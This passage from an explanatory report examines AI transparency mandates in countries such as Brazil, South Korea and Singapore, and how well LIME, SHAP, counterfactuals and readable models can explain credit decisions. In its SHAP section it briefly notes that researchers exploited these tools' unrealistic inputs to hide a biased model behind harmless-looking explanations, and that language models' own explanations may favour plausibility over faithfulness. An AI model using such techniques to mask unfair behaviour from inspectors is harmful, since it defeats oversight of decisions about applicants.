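# AI transparency mandates outside the EU and US, and what interpretability can deliver

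## Kinds of transparency duty and kinds of explanation

AI transparency mandates require companies and public bodies to disclose that they use artificial intelligence, describe how their systems work, or give reasons for what the systems produce. Outside the European Union and the United States, authorities in Brazil, South Korea, China, India, Singapore and several other countries have adopted or drafted such mandates. Each requirement in them is a transparency duty. Whether a company can fulfill a duty depends partly on the legal wording and partly on how well researchers can interpret or explain machine-learning models. Lawyers and engineers use many of the same words for different things, so those words need defining first.

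The usual example is a refused loan. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an interview study with experts about explanations under European data-protection law, describes a bank that scores the risk of each application with a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. The bank grants the loan if the score is below 0.5 and refuses it otherwise. The model misjudged nearly one case in five (its accuracy was 0.815).

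An applicant this bank has turned down may want an explanation for two different purposes. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, separates challenging a decision from changing one's behaviour to get a better result next time. An applicant who wants to challenge the refusal has to learn whether the bank held a wrong figure or drew a bad inference from a correct one, while one who wants a better result next time needs to know what to change and by how much.

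An explanation of one customer's result is of little use to the bank's validator, who checks the model independently of the team that built it. The validator needs to know what drives scores across the whole loan book and where the model fails. The regulator needs to know whether the bank has the model under control, and whether the model could be underpricing risk or discriminating unlawfully without anybody noticing. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on a Bank of England staff blog, concluded that no single way of explaining a complex model suits everyone. *Explaining why the computer says 'no'*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), likewise argues that the right explanation depends on the type of decision and who is asking.

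### Five duties

Rules on AI transparency contain five kinds of duty. For the bank they would come to roughly this:

| Duty | What the bank would hand over | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI is in use | A statement that an automated system scores loan applications | The applicant |
| Labels on generated content | A mark on text, images or audio from a generative system, such as an AI-written refusal letter | Anyone who sees the content |
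| Description of the system | A document on the model's purpose, training data, inputs, accuracy and known limits | The public, customers or an authority |
| Reasons for one decision | An account of why this application scored 0.5 or more | The applicant |
| Access for a supervisor | Records, test results and sometimes the model itself | The regulator |

Only some of these duties require interpretability, meaning an understanding of a model's internal workings, which people get by reading a simple model directly or by studying a complex one. A notice doesn't require it, because the bank already knows whether it uses a model and can say so without anyone having studied how the model works. Australia's amended Privacy Act, for example, requires organisations to disclose when they make automated decisions (decisions about a person with little or no human judgement), according to the *Global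 AI Law and Policy Tracker* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Labels don't require interpretability either, though making a mark that stays attached is a separate engineering problem.

Describing the system is mostly a matter of good record keeping. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed financial supervisors' guidelines on managing model risk in five countries. Those supervisors expect documentation to cover a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations, among other things. The logic is difficult to document because the bank can describe exactly how the training procedure grew the forest without knowing what rule the finished forest applies to a self-employed applicant with two credit cards.

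A duty to give reasons for one decision requires someone either to read the model or to compute a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training for a model that nobody can read directly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a bank whose credit model consists of several hundred trees. Unlike a simple regression, this model has no coefficients for the bank to quote. The bank can report the input that a local approximation ranks highest, report the change that would have reversed the decision, or send a sentence that a loan officer writes afterward. These are very different kinds of evidence, but an applicant might receive any of them under the same heading.

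A firm can hand over its files to a supervisor without any interpretability, but the supervisor may need a good deal of it to make sense of them. Access also gives the supervisor only what the firm itself knows. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which half of the respondents reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they use, because the models came from third parties.

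### One output or the whole model

A local explanation identifies the inputs that drove one output, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues match local explanations to customers and global ones to developers, validators and regulators, which fits the loan example well.

Confusing global and local explanations can mislead both applicants and validators. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) gives the example of a credit model that assigns half of the weight to income overall, although credit history decides one applicant's case. If the bank tells this applicant that income counts most, it describes the model accurately but misleads the applicant, who may look for a better-paid job when the obstacle was an old missed payment. A validator who reads a hundred local explanations also cannot assume that the pattern in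 them holds for the remaining customers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list this failure to generalise among the known limits of explanation techniques.

Even a correct local explanation may not help the applicant. Despite its title, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* supports giving consumers a rationale, but it argues that purely technical detail doesn't give applicants knowledge they can act on. One remedy is the counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have to differ for the decision to change. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an example in which a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have secured the loan. That helps the applicant but is almost no use to a validator who wants to know whether the model treats income sensibly.

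### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, most applicants refused a loan will find "Your income was too low for the amount requested" reasonable, whether or not income affected their score.

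Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since legal consequences follow from it. A loan decision seems to me to differ only in the stakes.

The same holds for a refused borrower who drops a valid complaint because the reason in the letter sounded right.

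People cannot tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone able to judge this would already have to understand the model, and so would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions with explanations does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when it highlighted words, and their performance would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

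Researchers therefore fall back on indirect tests, and Jacovi and Goldberg trace these to three assumptions:

- Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently is unfaithful.
- A model reasons similarly about similar cases that it decides similarly, so two near-identical applicants with the same result should get near-identical explanations.
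- Some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. If the explanation names credit history as decisive, erasing the credit history should change the decision.

All three are open to doubt. Two banks could refuse exactly the same people using different calculations, and income and debt do not contribute independently to a person's ability to repay. The tests are better at exposing a bad explanation than at confirming a good one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models. Language models can write fluent accounts of their own answers, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train them favours plausibility.

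One response is to avoid the problem by using only models that people can read, such as a short decision tree. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat such models as inherently explainable, but Jacovi and Goldberg regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that somebody has to verify. They note that researchers once said it of attention mechanisms, a component of language models, before later work cast doubt on it. The claim seems safe enough for a short tree but gets weaker as the tree grows. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes.

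Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness is the wrong standard, because an explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use or group of similar cases. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reach much the same view from the supervisor's side. They note that the answer to whether a model is explainable may be "yes, to a certain extent", whereas whether a bank has sent a notice is usually a yes-or-no question.

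### What "explanation" can mean in a rule

The ICO's guidance uses "explanation" broadly. It divides explanations into process-based ones, which show that the organisation followed good practice, and outcome-based ones, which clarify a particular result. It then lists six types: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Only the rationale explanation deals directly with why the model produced its output. A responsibility explanation tells the applicant who runs the system and whom to contact for a human review, and a data explanation covers which data went into the decision. The bank could supply both without any interpretability.

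The ICO intends organisations to combine these types to suit the case. A rule that requires only an "explanation" leaves the choice of type to the firm, which has every reason to choose the cheapest. *The explanation dialogues* acknowledges that a bank's interests may differ from its customer's, and the study had to assume that the bank explained itself truthfully.

The related terms are also used inconsistently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it did so, and they note that the US standards agency NIST does the reverse. In what follows, a system is explainable if someone can state the important reasons for its output in a form the audience understands. The law firm Baker McKenzie's comparison of Asia-Pacific markets, *APAC and EU AI Governance Principles and Regulatory Landscape* (2026), treats transparency,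 explainability and auditability as a single principle. Policy documents tend to group them this way, but a bank can be transparent about using a model that it cannot explain.

### Legal weight

The same sentence about explanations can bind a bank or merely encourage it, depending on the instrument that contains it.

A statute, such as South Korea's AI Basic Act, is a law that a legislature has passed, and it binds everyone within its scope. A bill is not yet binding; Brazil's bill 2338/2023 had passed the Senate but was still under discussion in the Chamber of Deputies on 1 October 2026, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). A ministry or agency issues binding rules, such as China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation, which have legal force but are not statutes. Companies may adopt or ignore voluntary frameworks such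 as Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard.

Supervisory guidance is harder to classify. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026, as Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reported. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives two starting dates, in October 2027 and October 2028. An MAS notice is legally binding, and contravening one is a crime, as Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* explains. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence and brings no civil penalty, according to the compliance site AML-CFT's classification of MAS instruments. But Baker McKenzie adds, in a discussion of outsourcing, that MAS may take non-compliance into account when it assesses an institution. A bank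 that depends on its supervisor's good opinion will probably take such guidance more seriously than its formal status suggests.

### Three possible verdicts on a duty

Whether or not a transparency duty is legally binding, firms may be able to comply usefully, comply without achieving anything, or not comply at all. The outcome depends on both the duty and the kind of system. For example, a bank that uses a short points table can easily give reasons for a particular refusal, while one that uses a large neural network may be unable to.

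If firms can meet a duty, an outsider can detect a false answer. Two competent people with the same records would write much the same answer, and an inspector could check it against the facts. Notices usually meet this test, as do statements about which data the bank used. A notice doesn't explain why the system produced its result, but this isn't a flaw, because it isn't meant to.

Firms cannot meet a transparency duty if no known method delivers what it demands for the system in question. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that if supervisors strictly required a bank to show how a deep neural network arrived at an outcome, the bank would fail, because nobody can conclusively attribute the output to combinations of inputs. Signs of such a duty are that firms go back to a simpler model, or that the authority writes in an exception or accepts compensating controls, meaning extra testing,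 monitoring or limits on use in place of a full explanation. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is strict about models from outside suppliers, and its standards treat any that the firm does not fully understand as unfit for purpose.

A transparency duty is hollow if a firm can formally comply without giving the audience reliable information about the system's reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that an explanation offered as proof of fairness may be "evidence only that the explanation was generated". Signs of a hollow duty include an inspector who checks that a document exists but never tests it against the model, a firm that chooses its own explanation method and reports no measure of faithfulness, and applicants with very different files who receive the same paragraph. The most telling check is whether a refusal letter would have read differently if the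 model had refused the applicant for another reason, because a letter that would have stayed the same tells the applicant nothing about why the model refused them.

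## Explanations computed from a model's inputs and outputs

The usual methods for explaining a single credit decision feed the model altered versions of the application and record how the score changes. A bank can use them without understanding the model's internal workings. Many, including the well-known tools LIME and SHAP, produce a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of responsibility for the output. Others produce a counterfactual, a change to the application that would have led to a different decision. A bank can put either kind of explanation in a letter, whether or not it accurately reflects how the model works.

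### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). Their premise was that a model too tangled to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. For a refused applicant, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The software makes several thousand altered copies of the application, each with some of the facts changed or removed.
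2. It runs every copy through the bank's model and keeps the scores.
3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the real application and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Close copies count for a lot and distant ones for almost nothing.
4. It fits a linear model with only a handful of inputs to those scores, minimising the sum of weight × (bank model's score − linear model's score)².
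5. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation.

This is cheap. On a 2016 laptop, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds with 5,000 copies.

LIME can expose problems that a model's accuracy doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A validator who learned this would reject the model despite its high accuracy.

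For an individual applicant, the linear model may fit badly. If the bank's score curves sharply even close to the application, a linear model can't approximate it, and the coefficients don't describe what the bank's model does. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the figure to the user. An inspector could ask a bank for that figure, which is needed to tell a good LIME explanation from a poor one.

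Measuring the fit also catches simple mistakes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes an error during development in which the code read the obvious-looking but wrong entry in LIME's output, which reversed the sign of every coefficient. The fit was worse than always predicting the average, and this revealed the error. A bank that made the same mistake and never measured fit would send applicants letters saying that their steady income had counted against them when it had helped them.

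### SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a team's winnings among its players. Their version, SHAP, treats the model's inputs as the players and divides among them the difference between an applicant's score and the average score in a reference population.

The calculation starts as if the bank knew nothing about the applicant, so that its best guess is the average score. It then reveals the applicant's facts one at a time. Each time the expected score moves, the fact just revealed gets the credit for the movement. Since the order of revealing can matter, SHAP averages over every possible order. As a formula, the share of input i is

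φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, M is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division meets three conditions. The shares and the average must add up to the actual score, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. This uniqueness probably explains much of SHAP's appeal, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that it holds only after somebody has fixed v, and the theorem gives no method for fixing it.

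A simple credit model shows why this matters. Suppose it predicts a default risk of 0.1 for everyone, plus 0.4 for people with high debt and another 0.4 for people with arrears. An applicant with both has a predicted risk of 0.9. In the reference population, 25% of people have high debt and 50% have arrears, independently of each other, so the average predicted risk is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4.

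| Order of revealing | Nothing known | After one fact | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, then arrears | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Arrears, then debt | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Learning about the debt raises the expected risk by 0.3 and learning about the arrears raises it by 0.2, whichever comes first. SHAP assigns debt and arrears these same values, so a letter that lists reasons by size would put debt first.

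If the two percentages are swapped, so that 50% of the reference population have high debt and 25% have arrears, debt gets 0.2 and arrears gets 0.3. The letter then lists arrears first, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

The SHAP calculation is correct. The model weights debt and arrears equally, but SHAP assigns a larger contribution to whichever is rarer, because that is where the applicant differs more from other people. This is a reasonable way to show applicants how they compare with the bank's other customers, but a poor way to explain what counted against them. LIME, run on the same model, would give debt and arrears 0.4 each. The bank also chooses the reference population, which could be everyone who applied last year or only the people it approved. A rule that requires "the main factors" without specifying that population leaves the order of the reasons partly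 up to the bank.

Averaging over orders matters when inputs interact. Suppose the risk is 0.9 for people with both debt and arrears, and 0.1 for everyone else. With the original percentages, debt gets 0.45 and arrears 0.25, even though clearing either one would lower the risk to 0.1.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) sets out two ways to fill in the facts not yet revealed. The observational version draws them from people who share the known facts, and the interventional version draws them from the whole population. Suppose a model never uses postcode, but arrears are more common in some districts. The observational version gives postcode a share, because knowing it changes what one expects about arrears, while the interventional version gives it zero. Someone looking for indirect discrimination might well prefer the observational figure, but someone asking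 what the model used needs the interventional one.

The interventional version has its own weakness. It combines facts into descriptions of people who couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old with twenty years in the same job. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that both LIME and SHAP run the model on unrealistic inputs, and that earlier researchers exploited this to hide a biased model behind harmless-looking explanations. A model can treat the artificial cases fairly and the real ones unfairly, and an inspector who sees only the explanations would miss the unfairness.

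### Why tree-based credit models are cheap to explain

Computing the Shapley formula exactly is impractical for a real credit model, since 30 inputs produce more than a billion sets S. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, Kernel SHAP, samples some of the sets and estimates the shares with a weighted regression.

The calculation can be shortened for trees because the leaf that an applicant reaches depends only on the few questions along one path, so most sets of inputs make no difference to any given leaf. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, an algorithm that sends all the sets down the tree together and tracks what proportion ends up in each leaf. The work grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the depth. For 500 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of six, that is a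 little over a million units of work.

This suits lenders, whose data come as tables. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that gradient-boosted trees (ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones) generally outperform deep neural networks on such data. A bank that uses this kind of model can attach SHAP values to every refusal with almost no extra computation, so SHAP is the natural choice wherever a rule requires reasons but doesn't specify how to compute them.

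### Counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* for telling people what would have had to be different for the decision to change. As with LIME and SHAP, the bank only needs to run its model to produce these explanations.

Suppose the bank in the small example refuses anyone with a risk above 0.6. The applicant's risk is 0.9. Clearing the debt would lower it to 0.5, and so would clearing the arrears. Both explanations are true and equally short. Neither depends on a reference population, so swapping the percentages does not affect them.

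Another advantage of counterfactuals is that anyone who can run the model can check them by entering the amended application and seeing whether it passes. An inspector with access to the model can therefore prove that a bank's counterfactual is false, which is much harder to do with a SHAP value.

The bank still has to choose which counterfactual to send. A lender that sells debt-consolidation loans has a motive to mention the debt. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warned that such explanations give decision makers unchecked power, which seems right even for a model with two inputs. With thirty inputs, there may be a great many combinations of changes that would lead to approval. Sending several counterfactuals would help, though with too many the letter would become a long list.

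*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes counterfactuals that give necessary reasons from those that give sufficient ones, and finds that nearly all existing tools produce one family of sufficient reasons. In the example, clearing the debt is sufficient for approval but not necessary, since clearing the arrears would also be enough. If the bank's limit had been 0.4, the applicant would have had to clear both. An applicant who reads "you would have been approved without the high debt" can't tell which situation applies.

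The applicant may also be unable to do what the letter implies. An old missed payment stays on the record however promptly the applicant pays now. *The Hidden Assumptions* lists several conditions that must hold for the advice to be useful, including that the change corresponds to something a person can do and that it matters only for this decision. Selling a car to pay off a debt may satisfy the bank, but the applicant may then lose a job that is a long drive away.

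Causal links between inputs make this worse. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) observed that earlier methods treated inputs as if a person could change each one without affecting the others. An applicant who is told that a higher income would have secured the loan may change employers to get it, then be rejected again because the model also counts years in the current job. Advice that accounts for these links requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, which banks rarely have. If the causal model is wrong, the advice may not work.

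Finally, the model may change. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) found that existing methods assumed a fixed model and a world in which only the applicant acts. An applicant might spend a year paying off the debt, then return to find that the bank has retrained its model. The original letter was accurate about the model on the day of the refusal, and a law could require that accuracy. Requiring the letter to guarantee next year's decision would cost the bank far more, because it would have to honour old thresholds.

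### Different methods, different reasons

LIME and SHAP can disagree on a model with two inputs, so one would expect them to disagree on real models too. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often this happens, interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. 22 of them said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial disagree about whether bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it.

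Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets, including German Credit, which has 20 facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants. Among other things, they measured how much the methods' lists of top inputs overlapped and whether those inputs had the same order and sign. For a neural network trained on criminal-justice data with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced rankings that ran in opposite directions for several cases. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit. It was also stronger on text than on tabular data, and for most pairs under a tenth of the top words matched in rank. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when both worked with large patches of the picture (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two methods that score every pixel separately had a rank correlation of only 0.001.

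The study's best-known figure, that 86% of practitioners had no principled way to settle a disagreement, comes from 14 people. Half of them had a favourite method or a rule of thumb, about a third had no answer, and two proposed measuring fidelity. I would not put much weight on the percentage, but it's hard to see what principled way most of them could have used in 2022.

More recent work helps explain why the methods disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats them as computing different quantities, so different results need not mean that one method is wrong. *GRANITE* (2026) addresses two main sources of disagreement, which are how methods handle interactions between inputs and how they handle correlated inputs. It divides applicants into regions where neither interactions nor correlations matter much, so that the methods agree within each region.

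*XALIGN* (2026) again used German Credit, this time to compare TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME. The three showed similar patterns for loan length, loan amount, checking account status and some categories of savings. They diverged in other areas, including where data were sparse or inputs interacted. *XALIGN* treats agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. That seems reasonable for a validator deciding what to examine more closely, but TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP both aim to compute Shapley values, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between LIME and either one.

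The same explanation method can give different reasons for the same decisions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model and found that models with matching predictions got different attributions. According to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, earlier research had established that SHAP is also sensitive to how data is represented, for instance whether a bank enters an age as 34 or as a band from 30 to 39.

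*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the Lean proof assistant, that some of this is unavoidable. Suppose that income and monthly card spending rise and fall together. Two training runs can then produce equally good models, one that relies mostly on income and one that relies mostly on spending. A faithful ranking of the inputs by importance has to put income first for one model and spending first for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, and a complete ranking has to put one input ahead of the other, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

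Completeness is probably the most sensible property for a bank to give up. The bank can report income and spending as a tie, or combine them into one reason ("your income and spending pattern"). A rule that demands a strict order of importance pushes the bank to give up one of the other two properties instead, and the applicant will not know which.

### What an attribution says about the model

The disagreements matter more because even a single attribution can fail to support a firm conclusion about the model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP attributions don't support firm conclusions about how the output would respond if one input changed a little, although SHAP is commonly used to predict this.

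If a model predicts risk from income alone, SHAP gives income a value equal to the applicant's risk minus the average risk. An applicant on £30,000 with a risk of 0.7, in a population that averages 0.4, gets +0.3 for income. That value is the same whether the predicted risk is higher or lower at £31,000, so it doesn't show whether earning more would reduce the applicant's risk.

The theorem generalises this to any method with two properties. The shares must add up to the gap between the score and the average, and an input that acts on its own must get the share it would get in a model with no other inputs. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. For any share and any behaviour near the applicant, there is a model that combines the two. One can construct it by keeping the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changing its behaviour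 for other members of the reference population until the average reaches the required value. Therefore, no test that relies on the share alone can guarantee better results than random guessing, in the sense that its guaranteed rate of correct detections never exceeds its worst rate of false alarms.

The theorem assumes a family of models flexible enough to bend like this. Neural networks are, but linear models aren't, so debt's positive share in the earlier linear example correctly indicates that clearing the debt lowers the risk. The theorem as stated also excludes tree ensembles, because they predict in flat steps and the construction uses slopes, but the arithmetic of the single-input case still applies to them.

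The result is also about the worst case, and training on real data might never produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and drew 20 cases to explain. For each case, they moved one input up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. Then they checked whether the attributions could have predicted two things: whether raising the input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all.

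SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, perhaps because they depend only on the model's behaviour near the case being explained. On images, all the methods performed close to chance. None of the models were tree ensembles, so the results are weaker evidence about a typical credit model than about a neural network doing the same job.

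Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the much simpler approach of deciding what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. One of their examples tests whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs moves the output by more than 1%. For a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs detect such effects more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A bank could do that many runs for a contested decision. The counterfactual applies the same idea with less computation, and for an applicant who wants to know what to change, it's a much safer basis for advice than a SHAP value.

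### Zero for the input that decided the case

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) made a different criticism of SHAP in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They count an input as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other inputs are. They found models in which a relevant input has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant input has a nonzero one.

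Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their inputs have no names, so call them arrears and high debt, and let the model produce a score:

| | High debt | No high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Arrears | 1 | 1 |
| No arrears | 1.5 | −0.5 |

In a population where all four combinations of arrears and debt are equally common, the average score is 0.75. An applicant with both scores 1, and the arrears alone determine this score because the debt makes no difference when there are arrears. Revealing the arrears before the debt raises the expected score by 0.25, and revealing them after the debt lowers it by 0.25. These changes cancel, so the arrears get a value of zero, while the debt gets 0.25. A letter based on these values would name the debt as the only reason.

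*InstaSHAP* (2025) counters that one should judge whether an input matters by how its share varies over the whole population. In the function cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), for example, the share of x₁ is cos(2πx₁). That share is zero at some points, such as x₁ = 0.25, but the function still depends on x₁.

This seems right as a general defence of Shapley values, and it helps a validator, who can look at the whole population. It doesn't help the applicant much, because the applicant has only one data point, and a value of zero there may mean either that the input had no effect or that its effects cancelled out.

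Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but redefining v, so that v(S) is 1 if the facts in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the table above, arrears then get 1 and debt gets 0. For the refusal in the earlier example, where the bank needed both problems to go above 0.6, the corrected scores are 0.5 each, and they don't change when the percentages in the population swap.

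A guarantee, however, has to cover every conceivable applicant, including combinations of inputs that never occur, and there is no efficient way to check this for complex models. Their tool, nuSHAP, checks a sample instead. They compared its rankings with those of ordinary SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and focuses on the top five inputs. For boosted trees, the average overlap was between 0.05 and 0.43. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools, which is an overstatement, since the overlap reached 0.84 for one of the decision trees. Still, for boosted trees, which lenders like, the two tools would often produce different letters.

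The software adds its own errors. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP tool's rankings with those from exact Shapley values for 3,200 cases from six small datasets. The rankings matched completely in 113 cases, or 3.5%.

### Models that people can read

All of these problems arise because the explanation is separate from the model. Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people in high-stakes settings should build models that are interpretable in the first place instead of producing separate explanations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review she co-wrote, made it a principle to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions if possible.

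The bank could print the small credit model in its letter to the applicant: everyone starts with one point, high debt adds four, arrears add four, and the bank refuses anyone with more than six. The applicant can then redo the sum, spot a wrong entry and work out both counterfactuals without help. Any two employees of the bank would write the same letter. This benefit disappears if the bank runs SHAP on its points table and reports only the top reason, because that reason depends on which reference population is used.

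Points tables and short decision trees are the simplest models of this kind. Generalised additive models (GAMs) are more flexible. They add up one curve per input, so a validator can check whether the curve for income, for example, makes sense.

The main objection to using a readable model is that it may be less accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* says that most algorithms perform about equally well on tabular data, and the accuracy figures in the study by Krishna and colleagues support this. On German Credit, their logistic regression, which is readable, was right 74% of the time, compared with 75% for the random forest, 70% for the neural network and 69% for the boosted trees. The test set had only 200 applicants, so the four-point gap between the logistic regression and the neural network is eight people, too few to show that the readable model was better. The results do suggest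 that the neural network, whose explanations disagreed so much, was unnecessary for this dataset.

Other comparisons find that readable models do perform worse, but mostly by a modest amount. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and the additive model 0.900. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) *XNNTab* (2025) reports F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, on seven datasets. XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, beat the better of logistic regression and a decision tree by between 0.015 and 0.042 on five of them, and by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks that also found a limited loss in performance. The size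 of the loss evidently depends on the data, so a bank that says a readable model would perform too poorly should be able to produce the comparison on its own loan book, and a supervisor could reasonably ask for it.

Even a small loss of accuracy can matter to a large lender, so there is a case for keeping the black box. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* built a new predictor from a model's explanations and measured how much worse it did than the model itself. The difference was small on the datasets it tested, and it concludes that an accurate black box with explanations keeps the accuracy and gives up little of what a readable model would have shown. This result is encouraging for validators, but it is a weaker answer to Rudin, who is concerned with high-stakes decisions about particular people, because explanations can reproduce a model's predictions well across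 thousands of cases and still give the wrong reason for one of them.

Readable models also become less readable as people improve them. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that additive models with terms for pairs of inputs are hard to read in practice, although researchers regard them as glass boxes because anyone can plot each pair as a contour map. The maps are so irregular, according to Koike, that a practitioner can't interpret them or compare them with what experts know. Forcing every map into one simple shape kept accuracy comparable to that of standard additive models on six benchmarks and close to that of more elaborate ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets, found that methods explicitly designed to produce sparse models take significantly longer to train. Neither problem is a reason for a lender to give up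 on readable models, but a lender can conclude very little from a supplier's description of a model as "interpretable".

Using an inherently interpretable model, such as a points table, stops being an option when the inputs are not tabular. This boundary is not fixed, because *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites image classifiers that gained interpretability without losing accuracy. But *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* describes deep neural networks as generally the best performers when data are plentiful, and a points table cannot process a customer's email or write a reply. Attribution methods are unlikely to fill the gap, since Krishna and colleagues found that they disagree with one another more on text than on tabular data.

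## Explanations that language models give of their own answers

A bank that wants to automate decisions based on hardship letters or business plans may turn to a language model, because a points table can't process such documents. If the law requires reasons, the easiest way to produce them is to ask the model why it refused the application and paste the reply into the refusal letter. The reply will be fluent and will mention details from the applicant's file.

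*LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) proposes language models that make a decision and write a short explanation suited to the reader, in settings such as mortgage approval. Attribution methods are brittle and open to manipulation, as the paper argues in part of its case, but that doesn't make the model's written explanations any more reliable.

### When the language model only writes the letter

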